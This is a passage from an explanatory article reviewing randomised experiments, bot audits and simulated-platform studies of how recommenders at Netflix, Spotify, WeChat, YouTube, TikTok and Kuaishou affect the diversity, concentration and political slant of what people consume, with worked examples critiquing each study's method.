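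Targeting helped moderately popular titles most. Almost everyone already likes the biggest hits, and the most obscure titles may have too small an audience for Netflix to find. This result agrees with the holdback but doesn't independently confirm it, because the studies share several authors and use data from the same company in the same few months.

With matrix factorisation, taste, targeting and exposure mattered about equally. With random recommendations, exposure explained nearly everything, since nobody was choosing whom to target.

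### Is exposure as good as random?

The split depends on separating the effect of a recommendation from the taste that led Netflix to make it. Zielnicki and colleagues assume that, among people with the same observed characteristics, who gets a particular recommendation is effectively random. This is plausible because Netflix deliberately adds some randomness to its homepage to learn what people like. Two people with identical histories might see the same thriller in different places, or only one might see it. If the one who sees it is more likely to watch it, the recommendation is probably the reason.

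The assumption fails if the recommender uses relevant information that the model lacks. The model describes viewers by what they have watched, but Gomez-Uribe and Hunt mention that Netflix also records the device and the time of day. Suppose Netflix recommends a cartoon to a household on Saturday mornings, when the children are usually watching. The family might have picked the cartoon anyway, but the model would attribute too much of the viewing to the recommendation.

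To check their model, the researchers ran a five-week experiment in which Netflix changed recommendations at random. There were eight treatment groups of about a million people each. In each group, Netflix showed one category of titles, such as films or unscripted shows, more often and a random selection of other titles less often.

They then looked at where the lost viewing went. If the demoted titles lost 1,000 plays and a crime series gained 50, the series' "diversion ratio" would be 5%. The model's predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with those in the experiment and explained about 73% of their variation.

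That is a good result for a model trained only on the control group. But it tests whether the model can predict how people switch between titles, not whether the split into taste, targeting and exposure is right. The homepage changes were also no bigger than those in Netflix's routine tests. A model can predict the effects of such changes well and still be wrong about what people would do if every recommendation were random.

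The researchers also fitted the model to data from some of these randomised experiments instead of ordinary viewing, and got similar estimates of the recommendation bonus. This gives the split better support, because it makes it less likely that hidden differences in taste seriously distorted the original estimates.

### How far the results carry

Everyone who wrote the holdback study worked for Netflix during the research. Of the six people who wrote the structural study, five were employees with a financial stake in the company, and the sixth, Aridor, was a paid contractor. These ties don't make the studies wrong, but outsiders can't easily check the findings. Netflix's public reports cover about 99% of viewing, so anyone can estimate how concentrated viewing is overall, but not how concentration differed between the experimental groups.

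The holdback also can't show the effect of having recommendations at all, because both groups had a good recommender. Spotify has tested a larger change, from unpersonalised to personalised recommendations.

The holdback also doesn't isolate the feedback loop. Netflix constantly adds titles, so even the frozen recommender presumably had to be trained on recent viewing, most of it by people with the newer version. As in the sleep-reminder test, this shared data could make the measured difference between the groups too small.

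These results are hard to apply to YouTube, mainly because its catalogue is so different. Netflix licenses or commissions everything it shows, and even a middling title has a lot of viewing data. YouTube has billions of videos, most of which have hardly any viewing data, so many may be more like the obscure documentary than the drama. Still, models that use a video's content, as YouTube's newer retrieval model does, rely less on viewing data.

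Netflix also chooses the artwork for its titles, so film-makers can't use lurid thumbnails to draw clicks away from each other. Nor can anyone flood the service with imitations of whatever it recommends most. On an open platform, a recommender that became better at finding audiences for middling videos would also change which videos people make. Creators might respond with better niche videos or with more clickbait.

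## Spotify and WeChat experiments on personalised recommendations

Large experiments at Spotify and the Chinese social platform WeChat compared personalised recommendations with another kind of recommendation, which Netflix's holdback did not do. Spotify's experiment covered podcasts and WeChat's covered articles, so neither is direct evidence about video, but both varied personalisation more directly than most public studies of video platforms.

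On Spotify, personalisation was associated with a narrower range of podcasts for each listener, and it made listeners less alike. On WeChat, a larger share of people's clicks were on topics new to them when an algorithm chose the articles than when friends did. The WeChat researchers didn't measure homogenisation or concentration.

### Ten podcasts to try

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyses a test that ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019 on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries. None had streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify before, and all had a row called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For the control group, the row contained the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age band and country. For the treatment group, a neural network picked ten podcasts based on each person's music listening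 and demographic details.

| | Control | Treatment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who streamed a podcast | 4.8% | 6.5% | +36.3% |
| Streams per user | 0.077 | 0.099 | +28.9% |
| Individual diversity among listeners (entropy) | 0.620 | 0.549 | −11.5% |
| Differences between listeners | 0.710 | 0.753 | +6.0% |
| Concentration on popular podcasts (Gini) | 0.692 | 0.642 | −7.2% |

Holtz and colleagues measured individual diversity with Shannon entropy, which is

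−Σ s × ln(s),

where s is the share of a person's streams in each of 13 categories, such as comedy or true crime. Entropy is 0 for someone who sticks to one category, 0.69 for an even split between two, and 1.39 for an even split between four.

The measure of differences between listeners compares each person's mix of categories with the average mix. With 13 categories, the published formula can produce values only up to about 0.52, but both groups' values are higher, so the direction of this change is more informative than its size.

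Personalised recommendations can narrow each person's listening while broadening the listening of the whole group, because a popularity list shows everyone the same podcasts. Suppose four people see the same popular row, and each streams one comedy podcast and one true-crime podcast. Each person's entropy is 0.69, their listening is identical, and the group covers two categories. With personalised rows, one person streams two comedy podcasts, another two about sport, the third two about business and the fourth two about music. Each person's entropy falls to 0, but their listening no longer overlaps and the group covers four categories.

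### Did anyone's listening narrow?

The fall in individual diversity is less certain than it looks, because it applies only to people who streamed a podcast, and the personalised row led more people to do so. When Holtz and colleagues included everyone, counting non-listeners as having zero diversity, average diversity, measured as entropy, rose by 21.2%.

About 48 of every 1,000 users in the control group listened, compared with about 65 in the treatment group. Suppose 48 of those 65 would have listened anyway and kept their average entropy of 0.62. If the other 17 averaged about 0.35, the group's average would fall to 0.549 even though no one's listening had narrowed.

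Holtz and colleagues tried to rule this out by estimating the effect on people who would have listened in either group, and found a fall of 11.3%. But their method comes close to assuming that the newcomers aren't the explanation, because it assumes that both sets of people would have listened equally broadly under the treatment, after adjusting for age, gender and account age.

Entropy is also a crude measure for people who have barely started listening. Listeners averaged about 1.6 streams in the control group and 1.5 in the treatment group. Spotify's data divide each stream evenly among the podcast's categories, so someone who plays a single episode of a parenting podcast with four category tags has an entropy of 1.39, while someone who plays two different podcasts tagged only as comedy has an entropy of 0. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall in entropy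 comes from people choosing podcasts with fewer tags.

The increase in listening, by contrast, comes from a straightforward comparison of the two randomised groups. The fall in concentration is also well supported, but the control group saw lists of the most popular podcasts, and personalised recommendations are bound to look varied next to those.

### What happened when the test ended

Holtz and colleagues followed both groups until mid-July. The differences in streams, individual diversity and similarity between listeners shrank quickly, and some vanished. This counts against the idea that brief exposure to personalised recommendations changes taste for long. If two weeks of them had done so, the treated listeners should have kept choosing differently after the recommendations stopped.

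This evidence is weaker because Spotify gave the personalised row to everyone in late May, after which the groups would probably have converged whether or not anyone's tastes had changed. The first few weeks after the test are more informative, since neither group had the row. Even so, a fortnight in which the typical listener streamed one or two episodes can't show the effects of years of recommendations.

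During the test, treated users also streamed 10.5% more podcasts from outside the home screen, mainly through search and their own libraries. These streams were slightly less diverse than the control group's. Holtz and colleagues suggest that recommendations may have affected what people looked for on their own. A simpler explanation is that people found a podcast in the row and later returned to it through their library. Spotify hid the row once a user had streamed or followed any podcast, so they couldn't return through it.

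The test also leaves out most of the feedback loop. Spotify chose each person's ten podcasts in advance and didn't update them, so the results show the effect of one round of personalisation. By contrast, the sleep reminders appeared on a platform that kept learning from people's responses, and their effect on night use lasted at least eight weeks.

### Why broad listeners might stay longer

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) analysed the July 2019 listening records of more than 100 million Spotify subscribers. They mapped songs so that those often found in the same playlists were close together, then measured how tightly each person's songs clustered. By this measure, someone who listens to a funk song and a Gregorian chant is more diverse than someone who listens to two Beatles songs, although both would have the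 same entropy if each song counted as its own category.

The vast majority of people listened to less diverse music when Spotify programmed it than when they chose it themselves. People whose listening became more diverse over a year tended to shift from programmed music towards their own searches and playlists.

Diverse listeners were also more likely to stay. Over the next year, the narrowest listeners among highly active subscribers left at a rate 3 percentage points above Spotify's average, while the broadest left at a rate 7 points below it. Among the most active users of the free version, the broadest listeners were 35 points more likely to become subscribers than the narrowest.

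Anderson and colleagues are clear that these associations don't establish causes. Someone might start a radio station based on a jazz song when they want an evening of jazz, and search for everything else themselves. Their programmed listening would be narrow even if it had no effect on their taste. Similarly, a love of music may lead people both to listen widely and to keep paying for Spotify. More varied playlists wouldn't turn casual listeners into music lovers, and might annoy them.

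Anderson and colleagues compared people who listened to similar amounts of music, but this removes only part of the problem. Two people can each play 500 songs a month even if one is exploring and the other has a playlist on in the background at work. To find out whether diversity keeps people subscribed, Spotify would have to give more varied recommendations to a randomly chosen group and follow them for months. Anderson and colleagues point out that even this experiment would be hard to design, because "diverse" can mean anything from carefully curated to completely random.

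"Programmed" listening also includes playlists made by human editors, so the results aren't only about algorithms. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of music streaming, found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations may push the diversity of listening in opposite directions, depending on the type of user.

Anderson and colleagues ran one randomised test, on 540,000 users of the free version. For a week, Spotify ordered the songs in a set of playlists by popularity for some users and by similarity to their past listening for others. Ordering by similarity rather than popularity increased the number of songs streamed by 25.7% among people with narrow tastes and by 10.0% among people with broad ones. The researchers didn't report whether it changed the diversity of anyone's listening. But if podcasts work the same way, the personalised podcast row would have attracted mostly people with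 narrow tastes, and that change in the audience could lower average entropy by itself.

### Articles from an algorithm or from friends

Huang, Ji and Lin (2025), in *Algorithms vs. Peers*, analysed a two-week experiment on 2,141,267 users of WeChat's "Top Stories" channel in January 2022. WeChat randomly divided them into three groups of about 714,000:

- One group got articles chosen by an algorithm.
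- Another got articles that their friends had shared, with the friends' names displayed.
- The third got articles that their friends had shared, with the names hidden.

WeChat gives every article one of 60 main topics. Huang and colleagues counted an article as novel to a user if the user hadn't clicked on anything with that topic in the month before the experiment. They also measured novelty by how much the article would add to the entropy of the topics the user had clicked on that month.

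The articles people saw through friends' shares were about 1.3% more likely to be on a new topic than those the algorithm chose. Among the articles people clicked on, however, the algorithm's were 2.8% more likely to be on a new topic than those shared by friends whose names were hidden. Displaying friends' names increased the novelty of clicks by only 0.7%. The entropy measure gave the same ordering.

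An invented example shows how an algorithm can display less novelty and still get more of it clicked.

| | Algorithm | Friends |
|---|---|---|
| Articles shown on new topics | 400 | 450 |
| Clicks on those articles | 32 (8%) | 27 (6%) |
| Articles shown on familiar topics | 600 | 550 |
| Clicks on those articles | 72 (12%) | 66 (12%) |
| New topics as a share of clicks | 31% | 29% |

In the real experiment, people in every group preferred familiar topics, and the odds of a click were roughly half as high for a new one. Compared with friends' shares shown without names, the algorithm raised the odds of a click by about 8% for familiar topics and 19% for new ones. It may have been better than friends at guessing which unfamiliar articles people would like, so the result doesn't mean it made them more curious.

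The true difference between algorithms and friends is probably larger than these figures. When people ran out of articles from friends, WeChat filled the rest of their feed with the algorithm's choices. Judging by the numbers of observations in the paper's regressions, friends had shared only about 12% of the articles that the two friend groups saw. Huang and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds, which is reasonable if the algorithm's articles had much the same effect in all three groups.

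The definition of novelty is a bigger limitation. Huang and colleagues compared every article with the month before the experiment, so a topic that was new on the first day still counted as new on the fourteenth. Suppose someone clicked on gardening articles for the first time and the algorithm then showed them nothing else. Every gardening click would count as novel, although this is exactly the narrowing that people worry about. People had clicked on only 12.5 articles on average in the month before the experiment, so a topic could also count as new just because they hadn't read about it recently.

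### How the comparison changes the answer

Personalisation seems to have narrowed people's choices in the Spotify experiment and broadened them in the WeChat experiment. Both results can be right, because the Spotify experiment compared personalised recommendations with popular ones, while the WeChat experiment compared them with friends' shares.

Suppose a reader's clicks last month were all on cooking and football. The table shows ten clicks this reader might make with each of three feeds. The third column gives the number of equally read topics that would produce the same HHI as those clicks.

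| Feed | Ten clicks | Equivalent number of topics | Clicks on new topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular articles | 4 celebrities, 3 politics, 3 cooking | 2.9 | 70% |
| Personalised | 6 cooking, 4 gardening | 1.9 | 40% |
| Friends' shares | 9 football, 1 travel | 1.2 | 10% |

The same personalised feed narrows this person's reading from 2.9 topics to 1.9 when compared with popular items, as in Spotify's experiment, but broadens it from 1.2 topics to 1.9 when compared with friends' shares, as in WeChat's. If Spotify had compared its personalised row with podcasts recommended by friends, it might therefore have reported that personalisation broadened listening. WeChat might have reported that its algorithm reduced clicks on new topics if it had used a list of popular articles as the comparison. Neither company published such a comparison, so it is not known whether the real results would have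 reversed.

The choice of measure also matters. WeChat's measure would have been useless in the podcast experiment because nobody in it had streamed a podcast on Spotify before, so every category would have been new for both groups. Spotify's measure would have worked on WeChat, and it would have shown when a reader clicked on nothing but gardening for two weeks.

Results also vary in experiments with other comparison groups. In *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, Lee and Hosanagar (2017) used a randomised experiment with more than a million users at a large North American retailer to compare "customers who bought this also bought" recommendations with no recommendations. The recommendations made total sales more concentrated, even though individual shoppers sometimes bought a wider range of products, because similar shoppers explored the same new products. Niche products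 sold more, but popular ones gained even more. In *The Editor vs. The Algorithm*, Claussen, Peukert and Sen compared personalised recommendations with a human editor's choices at a news site and found that personalisation reduced the diversity of what people read.

| | Personalised recommendations compared with | Each person's consumption | All consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Popular podcasts | Narrower among listeners | Less concentrated |
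| WeChat | Friends' shares | More clicks on new topics | Not measured |
| Retailer | No recommendations | Sometimes broader | More concentrated |
| News site | A human editor | Narrower | Not reported |

The comparison group can't explain all of these differences. The retailer's recommendations used what other shoppers had viewed or bought, which favours popular products, while Spotify's used each person's music. Lee and Hosanagar also counted individual products, whereas Spotify's measure of individual diversity used broad categories.

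Social recommendations don't always give the same result either. In 2012, the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu stopped recommending topics similar to those a user already liked, and instead based its recommendations on the activity of people in the user's network. According to a study by HKUST (2024), a Hong Kong university, users' interests then became less concentrated, and popular topics gained fewer subscribers than unpopular ones. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, and it compared two automated systems, whereas WeChat displayed friends' shares in the order they were made.

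Zielnicki and colleagues compared Netflix's system with random recommendations and with a list of hits, and found that the choice of baseline can affect the result even when the recommender, the catalogue and the measure stay the same.

Some users assigned to the two groups in Spotify's podcast test belonged to a long-term holdout and never saw the "Podcasts to Try" row. Holtz and colleagues left them out of the analysis. Including them as a further baseline could have shown whether the personalised row made listening more or less concentrated than having no row at all.

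## YouTube experiments that separate the algorithm from the viewer's choice

In early 2023, researchers ran bots that first copied real people's YouTube viewing and then followed only the site's recommendations. The bots then watched videos that were less partisan than the ones the people watched, especially when the people watched a lot of far-right content. In another experiment, on a copy of YouTube, changing the mix of recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their political opinions.

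Both studies measured the political slant of viewing, which isn't the same as individual diversity, homogenisation or concentration. Most of the recent evidence on variety of subject comes from bots on TikTok, and it covers the videos shown, not the ones people watch.

### What logs and scripted bots each miss

Netflix can randomise its own recommendations. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) point out in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* that outside researchers rarely get that kind of access. Most have studied either logs of what real people watched or bots that follow a script.

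*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) explains why neither is enough. Logs from the research company Nielsen, for instance, show which YouTube videos its panel members watched, but not which ones YouTube offered them. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) required both kinds of data, so its recommendations had to come from bots.

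Studies of such logs have found that people don't watch more radical videos as time passes, and that those who do watch them also tend to visit similar sites. This suggests that taste matters more than the algorithm. But YouTube might have been offering more extreme videos that people ignored.

Bots can record everything a platform offers, but they don't choose as people do. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* used 360 bots in six political groups, all registered as men aged 30 to 40. In other audits, bots had far more extreme viewing habits than any real person. According to *Systematic review*, which covers research on YouTube and problematic content, most studies didn't account for personalisation, and many followed random chains of recommendations from a starting video.

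Even a realistic bot's viewing would need to be compared with what the person it stands for would have watched without recommendations. Suppose a bot clicks on every top recommendation and 30% of what it watches is far-right. If the person would have watched 40% without recommendations, the recommender lowered the share.

### Bots that start with a real person's history

Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two methods. In Nielsen's records of desktop browsing by 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022, they found 4,583 people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. They cut these people's records into 24,871 stretches of 120 consecutive videos and picked 125 to replay. Of these, 32 came from viewers of almost entirely centrist channels, and 93 came from light (35), medium (41) and heavy (17) viewers of far-right channels.

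For each stretch, the test worked like this:

1. Four bots, each logged in to its own account, watched the person's first 60 videos. YouTube then had the same evidence about all four.
2. The control bot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos.
3. The three counterfactual bots stopped copying. One always clicked the "up next" video at the top of the sidebar, one picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
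4. The researchers scored the political slant of what each bot watched and compared the averages.

They repeated this two or three times for most stretches, because YouTube doesn't give identical accounts identical recommendations. In total, they did 1,304 runs of 120 videos.

Each video's score depends on its channel. Zero is the average, positive scores lean right, and the standard deviation is 0.08. The researchers counted anything more than two standard deviations to the right (0.16) as far-right. The part they attribute to the viewer's preference is

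control bot's average − counterfactual bot's average.

Here is the subtraction with invented scores for two viewers.

| | Far-right viewer | Gap | Centrist viewer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (the person's own path) | 0.18 | | 0.01 | |
| Up next | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Random from sidebar | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random from homepage | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The far-right viewer's own path is 0.11 further right than the "up next" path, a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations. The centrist's choices make almost no difference.

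### Who got milder videos

The real results had the same pattern. For centrist viewers, all four bots stayed near zero. In the preprint of the same paper, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) put the effect size for this group below 0.2, which is small by the usual convention. For the far-right group, all three counterfactual bots watched less partisan videos than the control, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers. Homepage picks were the least partisan of the three, and random sidebar picks were the most partisan. The results for far-left viewers were similar.

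The gap didn't grow or shrink over the 60 videos. That counts against the "rabbit hole" account, in which each recommendation is a little more extreme than the last.

The case for a general moderating effect is weaker. To summarise the results, the researchers fitted an equation that predicts the gap from what the person watched in the first half. For the "up next" bot, leaving out terms that round to zero, it is

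gap = 0.029 + 0.003 × far-right videos − 0.001 × centrist videos.

They read the positive 0.029 as confirmation that recommendations moderate viewing. In their equation, though, 0.029 is the prediction for someone who watched no far-right or centrist videos. The predicted gap is 0.139 for someone who watched 40 far-right videos and 10 centrist ones, and −0.021 for someone who watched 50 centrist videos and no far-right ones. The negative gap would put the recommendations slightly to the right of the viewer, but rounding makes that figure unreliable. The evidence for moderation clearly comes from the far-right viewers, whose group made up only about 1% of the original stretches.

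A recommender that moves far-right viewers towards the centre while leaving centrists where they are makes the two more alike in slant. In the invented example, the two people's own paths are 0.17 apart, but their "up next" paths are only 0.07 apart. This moderation is a form of homogenisation, though many people would welcome it. The researchers didn't calculate how alike different people's viewing was. They did check whether the recommendations led to more popular videos, which is relevant to concentration, and found no consistent effect.

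### What the subtraction leaves out

The control bot copies the viewing of someone who could see YouTube's recommendations the whole time. The subtraction therefore compares a person who chooses from recommendations, searches and links with a bot that watches whatever YouTube recommends. It doesn't measure how the same person's viewing would change without recommendations.

These can give opposite answers. Imagine a sidebar of 30 videos, where six far-right videos score 0.20 and the other 24 score 0.02. A bot that picks at random averages about 0.06. A far-right viewer who clicks only on the six averages 0.20, so the method attributes a gap of 0.14 to preference. Without the sidebar, the same person might have run out of far-right videos half the time and watched something milder, averaging 0.11. The sidebar would then have made this person's viewing more partisan by 0.09, even though picking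 from it at random would have made that viewing less partisan.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues' passive bots moved away from extreme videos, contrary to critics' claim that YouTube pulls passive viewers towards them. But people who search their recommendations for the most partisan videos may still find more of them than they would have found on their own.

The method, like Netflix's statistical model, counts a taste for far-right videos as the viewer's own, even if years of recommendations helped to form it. People who watch radical videos on YouTube also tend to visit similar sites elsewhere, which suggests that many of these tastes have other sources, but YouTube may have introduced some people to those sites.

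YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and said the changes cut watch time for borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Earlier claims about radicalisation could therefore have been right at the time, but nobody outside YouTube can now test the old system to check.

### How quickly YouTube forgets

A second experiment tested whether YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos to someone who has stopped watching them. Bots watched 30 videos that one of 44 medium or heavy far-right viewers had watched, then switched to videos that a centrist had watched. After about 30 centrist videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like a centrist's. The homepage also became much milder, but it still showed a few far-right videos after 90.

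Some bots had watched 120 far-right videos before they switched. Their sidebars recovered just as fast, but their homepages took longer.

This is good evidence that the sidebar doesn't trap people who completely change what they watch. It is weaker evidence about someone who is trying to change but still clicks on the occasional far-right video, because the bots switched completely. The bots also got through months of viewing in two or three days, so the result is measured in videos watched rather than time. *PersonaAct* ran a similar test on Chinese short-video apps, giving simulated users the opposite interests after 400 interactions. How easily they escaped their earlier recommendations depended on both the app and the persona.

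### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond when a recommender offers them something different, which bots can't show. Their paper, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, reports four studies with 8,883 Americans on a site built to look like YouTube. The site used real YouTube videos and recommendations, which the researchers filtered to control the political mix. They altered more than 130,000 recommendations and recorded over 31,000 decisions to watch, like, dislike or save a video.

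In the three main studies, each person saw an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. A random half of the participants got balanced lists, with two videos on each side of the issue. The rest got slanted lists, with three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the other side. Liberals and conservatives always started with a video from their own side, while moderates got one at random.

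The slanted list creates a small feedback loop, because each choice determines the next list. If people click at random, their first choice matches the opening video's side 75% of the time. Their second choice matches it if they kept to the same side both times or switched both times, which has a probability of 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%.

| Chance of matching the opening video's side | 1st choice | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Average |
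|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced list | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Slanted list | 75% | 62.5% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 61.7% |

If viewers clicked at random, the slanted list would raise the share of same-side videos by about 12 percentage points. In the experiment, it raised the share by 12 points for conservatives and 6 for liberals. Every group of liberals and conservatives also showed some preference of its own, choosing same-side videos 4 to 5 points more often than random clicking would predict.

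On this site, the mix on offer therefore affected the slant of viewing at least as much as partisan taste did. That seems to conflict with the bot experiments, in which taste seemed to dominate. But these participants had only one subject and four options, with no search box or subscriptions. They also had to judge a video's slant from its thumbnail, channel name and view count, and they often got it wrong, though they did better than chance. Committed partisans on the real YouTube have many more ways to find what they want.

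The clearest evidence of the loop comes from moderates, whose opening video was assigned at random. With slanted lists, those who started with a conservative video later chose far fewer liberal videos than those who started with a liberal one. The opening video made no detectable difference to their choices when the lists were balanced. Chance alone could therefore lead two similar people to watch politically different videos, although the table suggests that the difference would fade within a few videos if people clicked at random.

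Slanted lists didn't always make people watch longer. They increased watch time by 7.3 minutes for moderates who started with a liberal video in one of the minimum-wage studies, but reduced it by 4.9 minutes for moderates who started with a conservative video in the gun-control study. Both effects are large relative to the average watch time of 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that the "moderates" leaned liberal and disliked getting a run of conservative videos.

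### Small effects on opinion

The researchers measured opinions about the issue on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Slanted lists had a clear effect in only two cases, both in the same minimum-wage study. Conservatives moved 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. A shift of 0.05 is equivalent to a fifth of the people moving one step to the right on every five-point question. In the other comparisons, any effect was too small to detect. The three studies were large enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04.

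The fourth study tested rabbit holes by showing people a fixed series of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increasingly extreme series had no detectable extra effect on their opinions. Liu and colleagues also examined YouTube's actual recommendations and found that extreme videos led to slightly milder ones, consistent with the results from the counterfactual bots.

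One objection is that 23 minutes of viewing can't reproduce the effect of years. Liu and colleagues reply that other experiments have changed opinions with much less. They reviewed ten years of similar studies in the journal *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. This makes it harder to dismiss their experiment as a weak test, but it doesn't rule out an effect that builds up over hundreds of sessions. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Haroon and others that followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges towards balanced news changed what those people watched, again without a detectable change in attitudes.

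The lists also weren't personalised, and nobody could upload new videos in response. But the study depends less than most on how YouTube worked in a particular year, because the researchers set the slant themselves and made it stronger than YouTube's own.

### More of the same, or a mixture

Someone can watch equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing videos and still watch only politics. In the main studies on YouTube-like platforms, everyone watched videos about a single policy, so the studies couldn't test whether recommendations change the variety of subjects people watch.

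Kim and Lee (2026), in *WATCHLENS*, varied the subjects of the suggested videos instead. WatchLens, free software for running video experiments, records the recommendation rule and list position behind each view. To demonstrate it, they had 30 university students watch short videos for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. The site held 1,000 popular videos in five categories, and its main feed drew equally from all five. Next to each video, students saw suggestions either from the same category or from all five equally. Each student had two days with each type of suggestion, and two groups had them in opposite orders.

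| Typical student (median) | Mixed suggestions | Same category |
|---|---|---|
| Time on each video | 34.0 seconds | 44.8 seconds |
| Watch time per session | 700 seconds | 1,079 seconds |
| Videos per session | 23 | 25 |
| Visits from the feed that ended after one video | 51% | 34% |

All four differences are statistically significant. After a video, students with same-category suggestions went straight to another video 72.9% of the time, compared with 66.3% for those with mixed suggestions. Most of this gap came from students with mixed suggestions returning to the feed more often. The share who left the site was about the same in both groups (2.5% and 3.0%).

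If this holds more widely, training a recommender to maximise session length could narrow its suggestions, even if nobody designed it to do so. But the study is far too small to establish that. Its participants were all students who had to watch for 20 minutes a day. The median session was shorter than that under both rules, so same-category suggestions may have led to fewer, longer sessions without raising total viewing.

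The mixed list was also a weak comparison, because it took equal numbers of videos from each category regardless of what the student liked. A good recommender could work out which other subjects would appeal to each person. Kim and Lee also didn't report how varied each student's viewing was, so the results don't show how much that variety fell.

### How far TikTok narrows a feed

Researchers can use scripted bots to hold taste constant and see how a platform responds, though bots can't reveal a person's taste. For *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), Baumann, Arora and colleagues ran 42 bots in the summer of 2024, each for about a week and 3,000 videos. They assigned each bot an interest in gaming, food or both. A language model classified each video from its description and hashtags. If the video matched the bot's interests, the bot rewatched it, liked it and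 followed its creator. Otherwise it moved on after 5% to 10% of the video.

TikTok's recommendations shifted quickly, after an average of 66 videos for the gaming bots and 140 for the food bots. Over the whole run, gaming made up 67.4% of the videos shown to the gaming bots, and food made up 52.3% of those shown to the food bots. In the first five gaming runs, food made up at most 3.6%.

A feed that is 67.4% gaming has an HHI of at least 0.45, even if every other video is about a different subject. That makes it no more varied than a feed divided equally among 2.2 subjects. The food bots' feeds were no more varied than one divided equally among 3.7 subjects. These figures describe the diversity of what a single account is shown. Real people would probably get more variety because they behave less rigidly than bots.

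Bots that saw more videos matching their interests saw a smaller share of new hashtags, with a correlation of −0.92 for gaming. Part of this correlation arises simply because gaming videos tend to share hashtags. The researchers also wanted bots with no interests as a baseline, but TikTok removed those accounts.

Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* that narrowing depends on the subject. They ran 68 accounts for up to 16 days. One group of accounts started by watching 25 cooking videos and 25 on a polarising topic, then watched and liked anything on either subject that matched their assigned views. Such videos soon made up about 70% of their feeds, but nearly all were about cooking. Watching another 25 videos on the polarising topic after three days barely changed this.

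A second group started with only the polarising topic, though the bots still watched cooking videos when TikTok offered them. Each topic had eight accounts.

| Topic | Videos on the topic that TikTok showed |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

The bots followed the same rules for every topic, so changing tastes can't explain these differences. The supply of videos might explain them, since the feedback loop would magnify any surplus of cooking videos. Pecher and colleagues doubt that supply fully explains them, because hashtags about vaccines are about as popular as those about US politics. They suspect that TikTok holds back topics prone to misinformation. Hashtag counts only roughly indicate how many suitable videos were available that fortnight, so either explanation is possible.

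Audits of YouTube Shorts have reported both narrowing towards a topic and drift away from it. *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) found that bots that watched videos about Russia or China for longer got more relevant recommendations than bots that skipped every video after three seconds, which the researchers describe as a rapid narrowing. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) found that chains of recommendations drifted away from their starting topics. These findings can both be true, because watching for longer may slow the drift without stopping it. Neither directly measures variety, since a feed can leave one subject and settle on another.

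### Repeating an audit three years later

Audits go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier work in January and February 2025. Older studies had found that following a creator affected recommendations most, but in the new tests, watching a video for longer had the strongest effect.

TikTok may have changed, but part of the difference could come from the method. When the researchers asked TikTok for the data it held on their bots, most of the likes and follows were missing, but the viewing history was almost complete. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only through the website. The bots in the gaming and cooking audits also used the website, so TikTok may have ignored many of their likes too. If so, watching alone was enough to narrow their feeds.

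In the repeat study, the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were only about 10% similar by hashtag, compared with 35% in one of the original studies. What different users see on TikTok may therefore have become less alike in those years. But the result depends heavily on the measure. Feeds of accounts based in the United States were 25% to 38% similar by the strict measure, and 80% to 90% similar when a single matching hashtag, or part of one, was enough to count two videos as similar.

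## Short-video platforms that changed the mix of recommendations on purpose

Several large platforms have deliberately changed which subjects or creators their users see, and measured the results in randomised experiments. Adding variety reduced viewing time very little, but people didn't always watch a wider range of videos. Withholding some of the most popular creators made people watch less and upload more. The experiments cover diversity for individual viewers and the supply of videos, but none measured whether different people's viewing became more alike. They also didn't look at titles or thumbnails, so they are relevant to clickbait only because they show how creators respond to exposure.

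### How new users' viewing changed over a year

In *An Exploratory Study of Information Cocoon on Short-form Video Platform*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2022) followed 569,975 people from the day they joined Kuaishou, 1 January 2021, until the end of that year. "Information cocoon" is a common term in China for a narrow range of content that someone is stuck with, whatever the cause.

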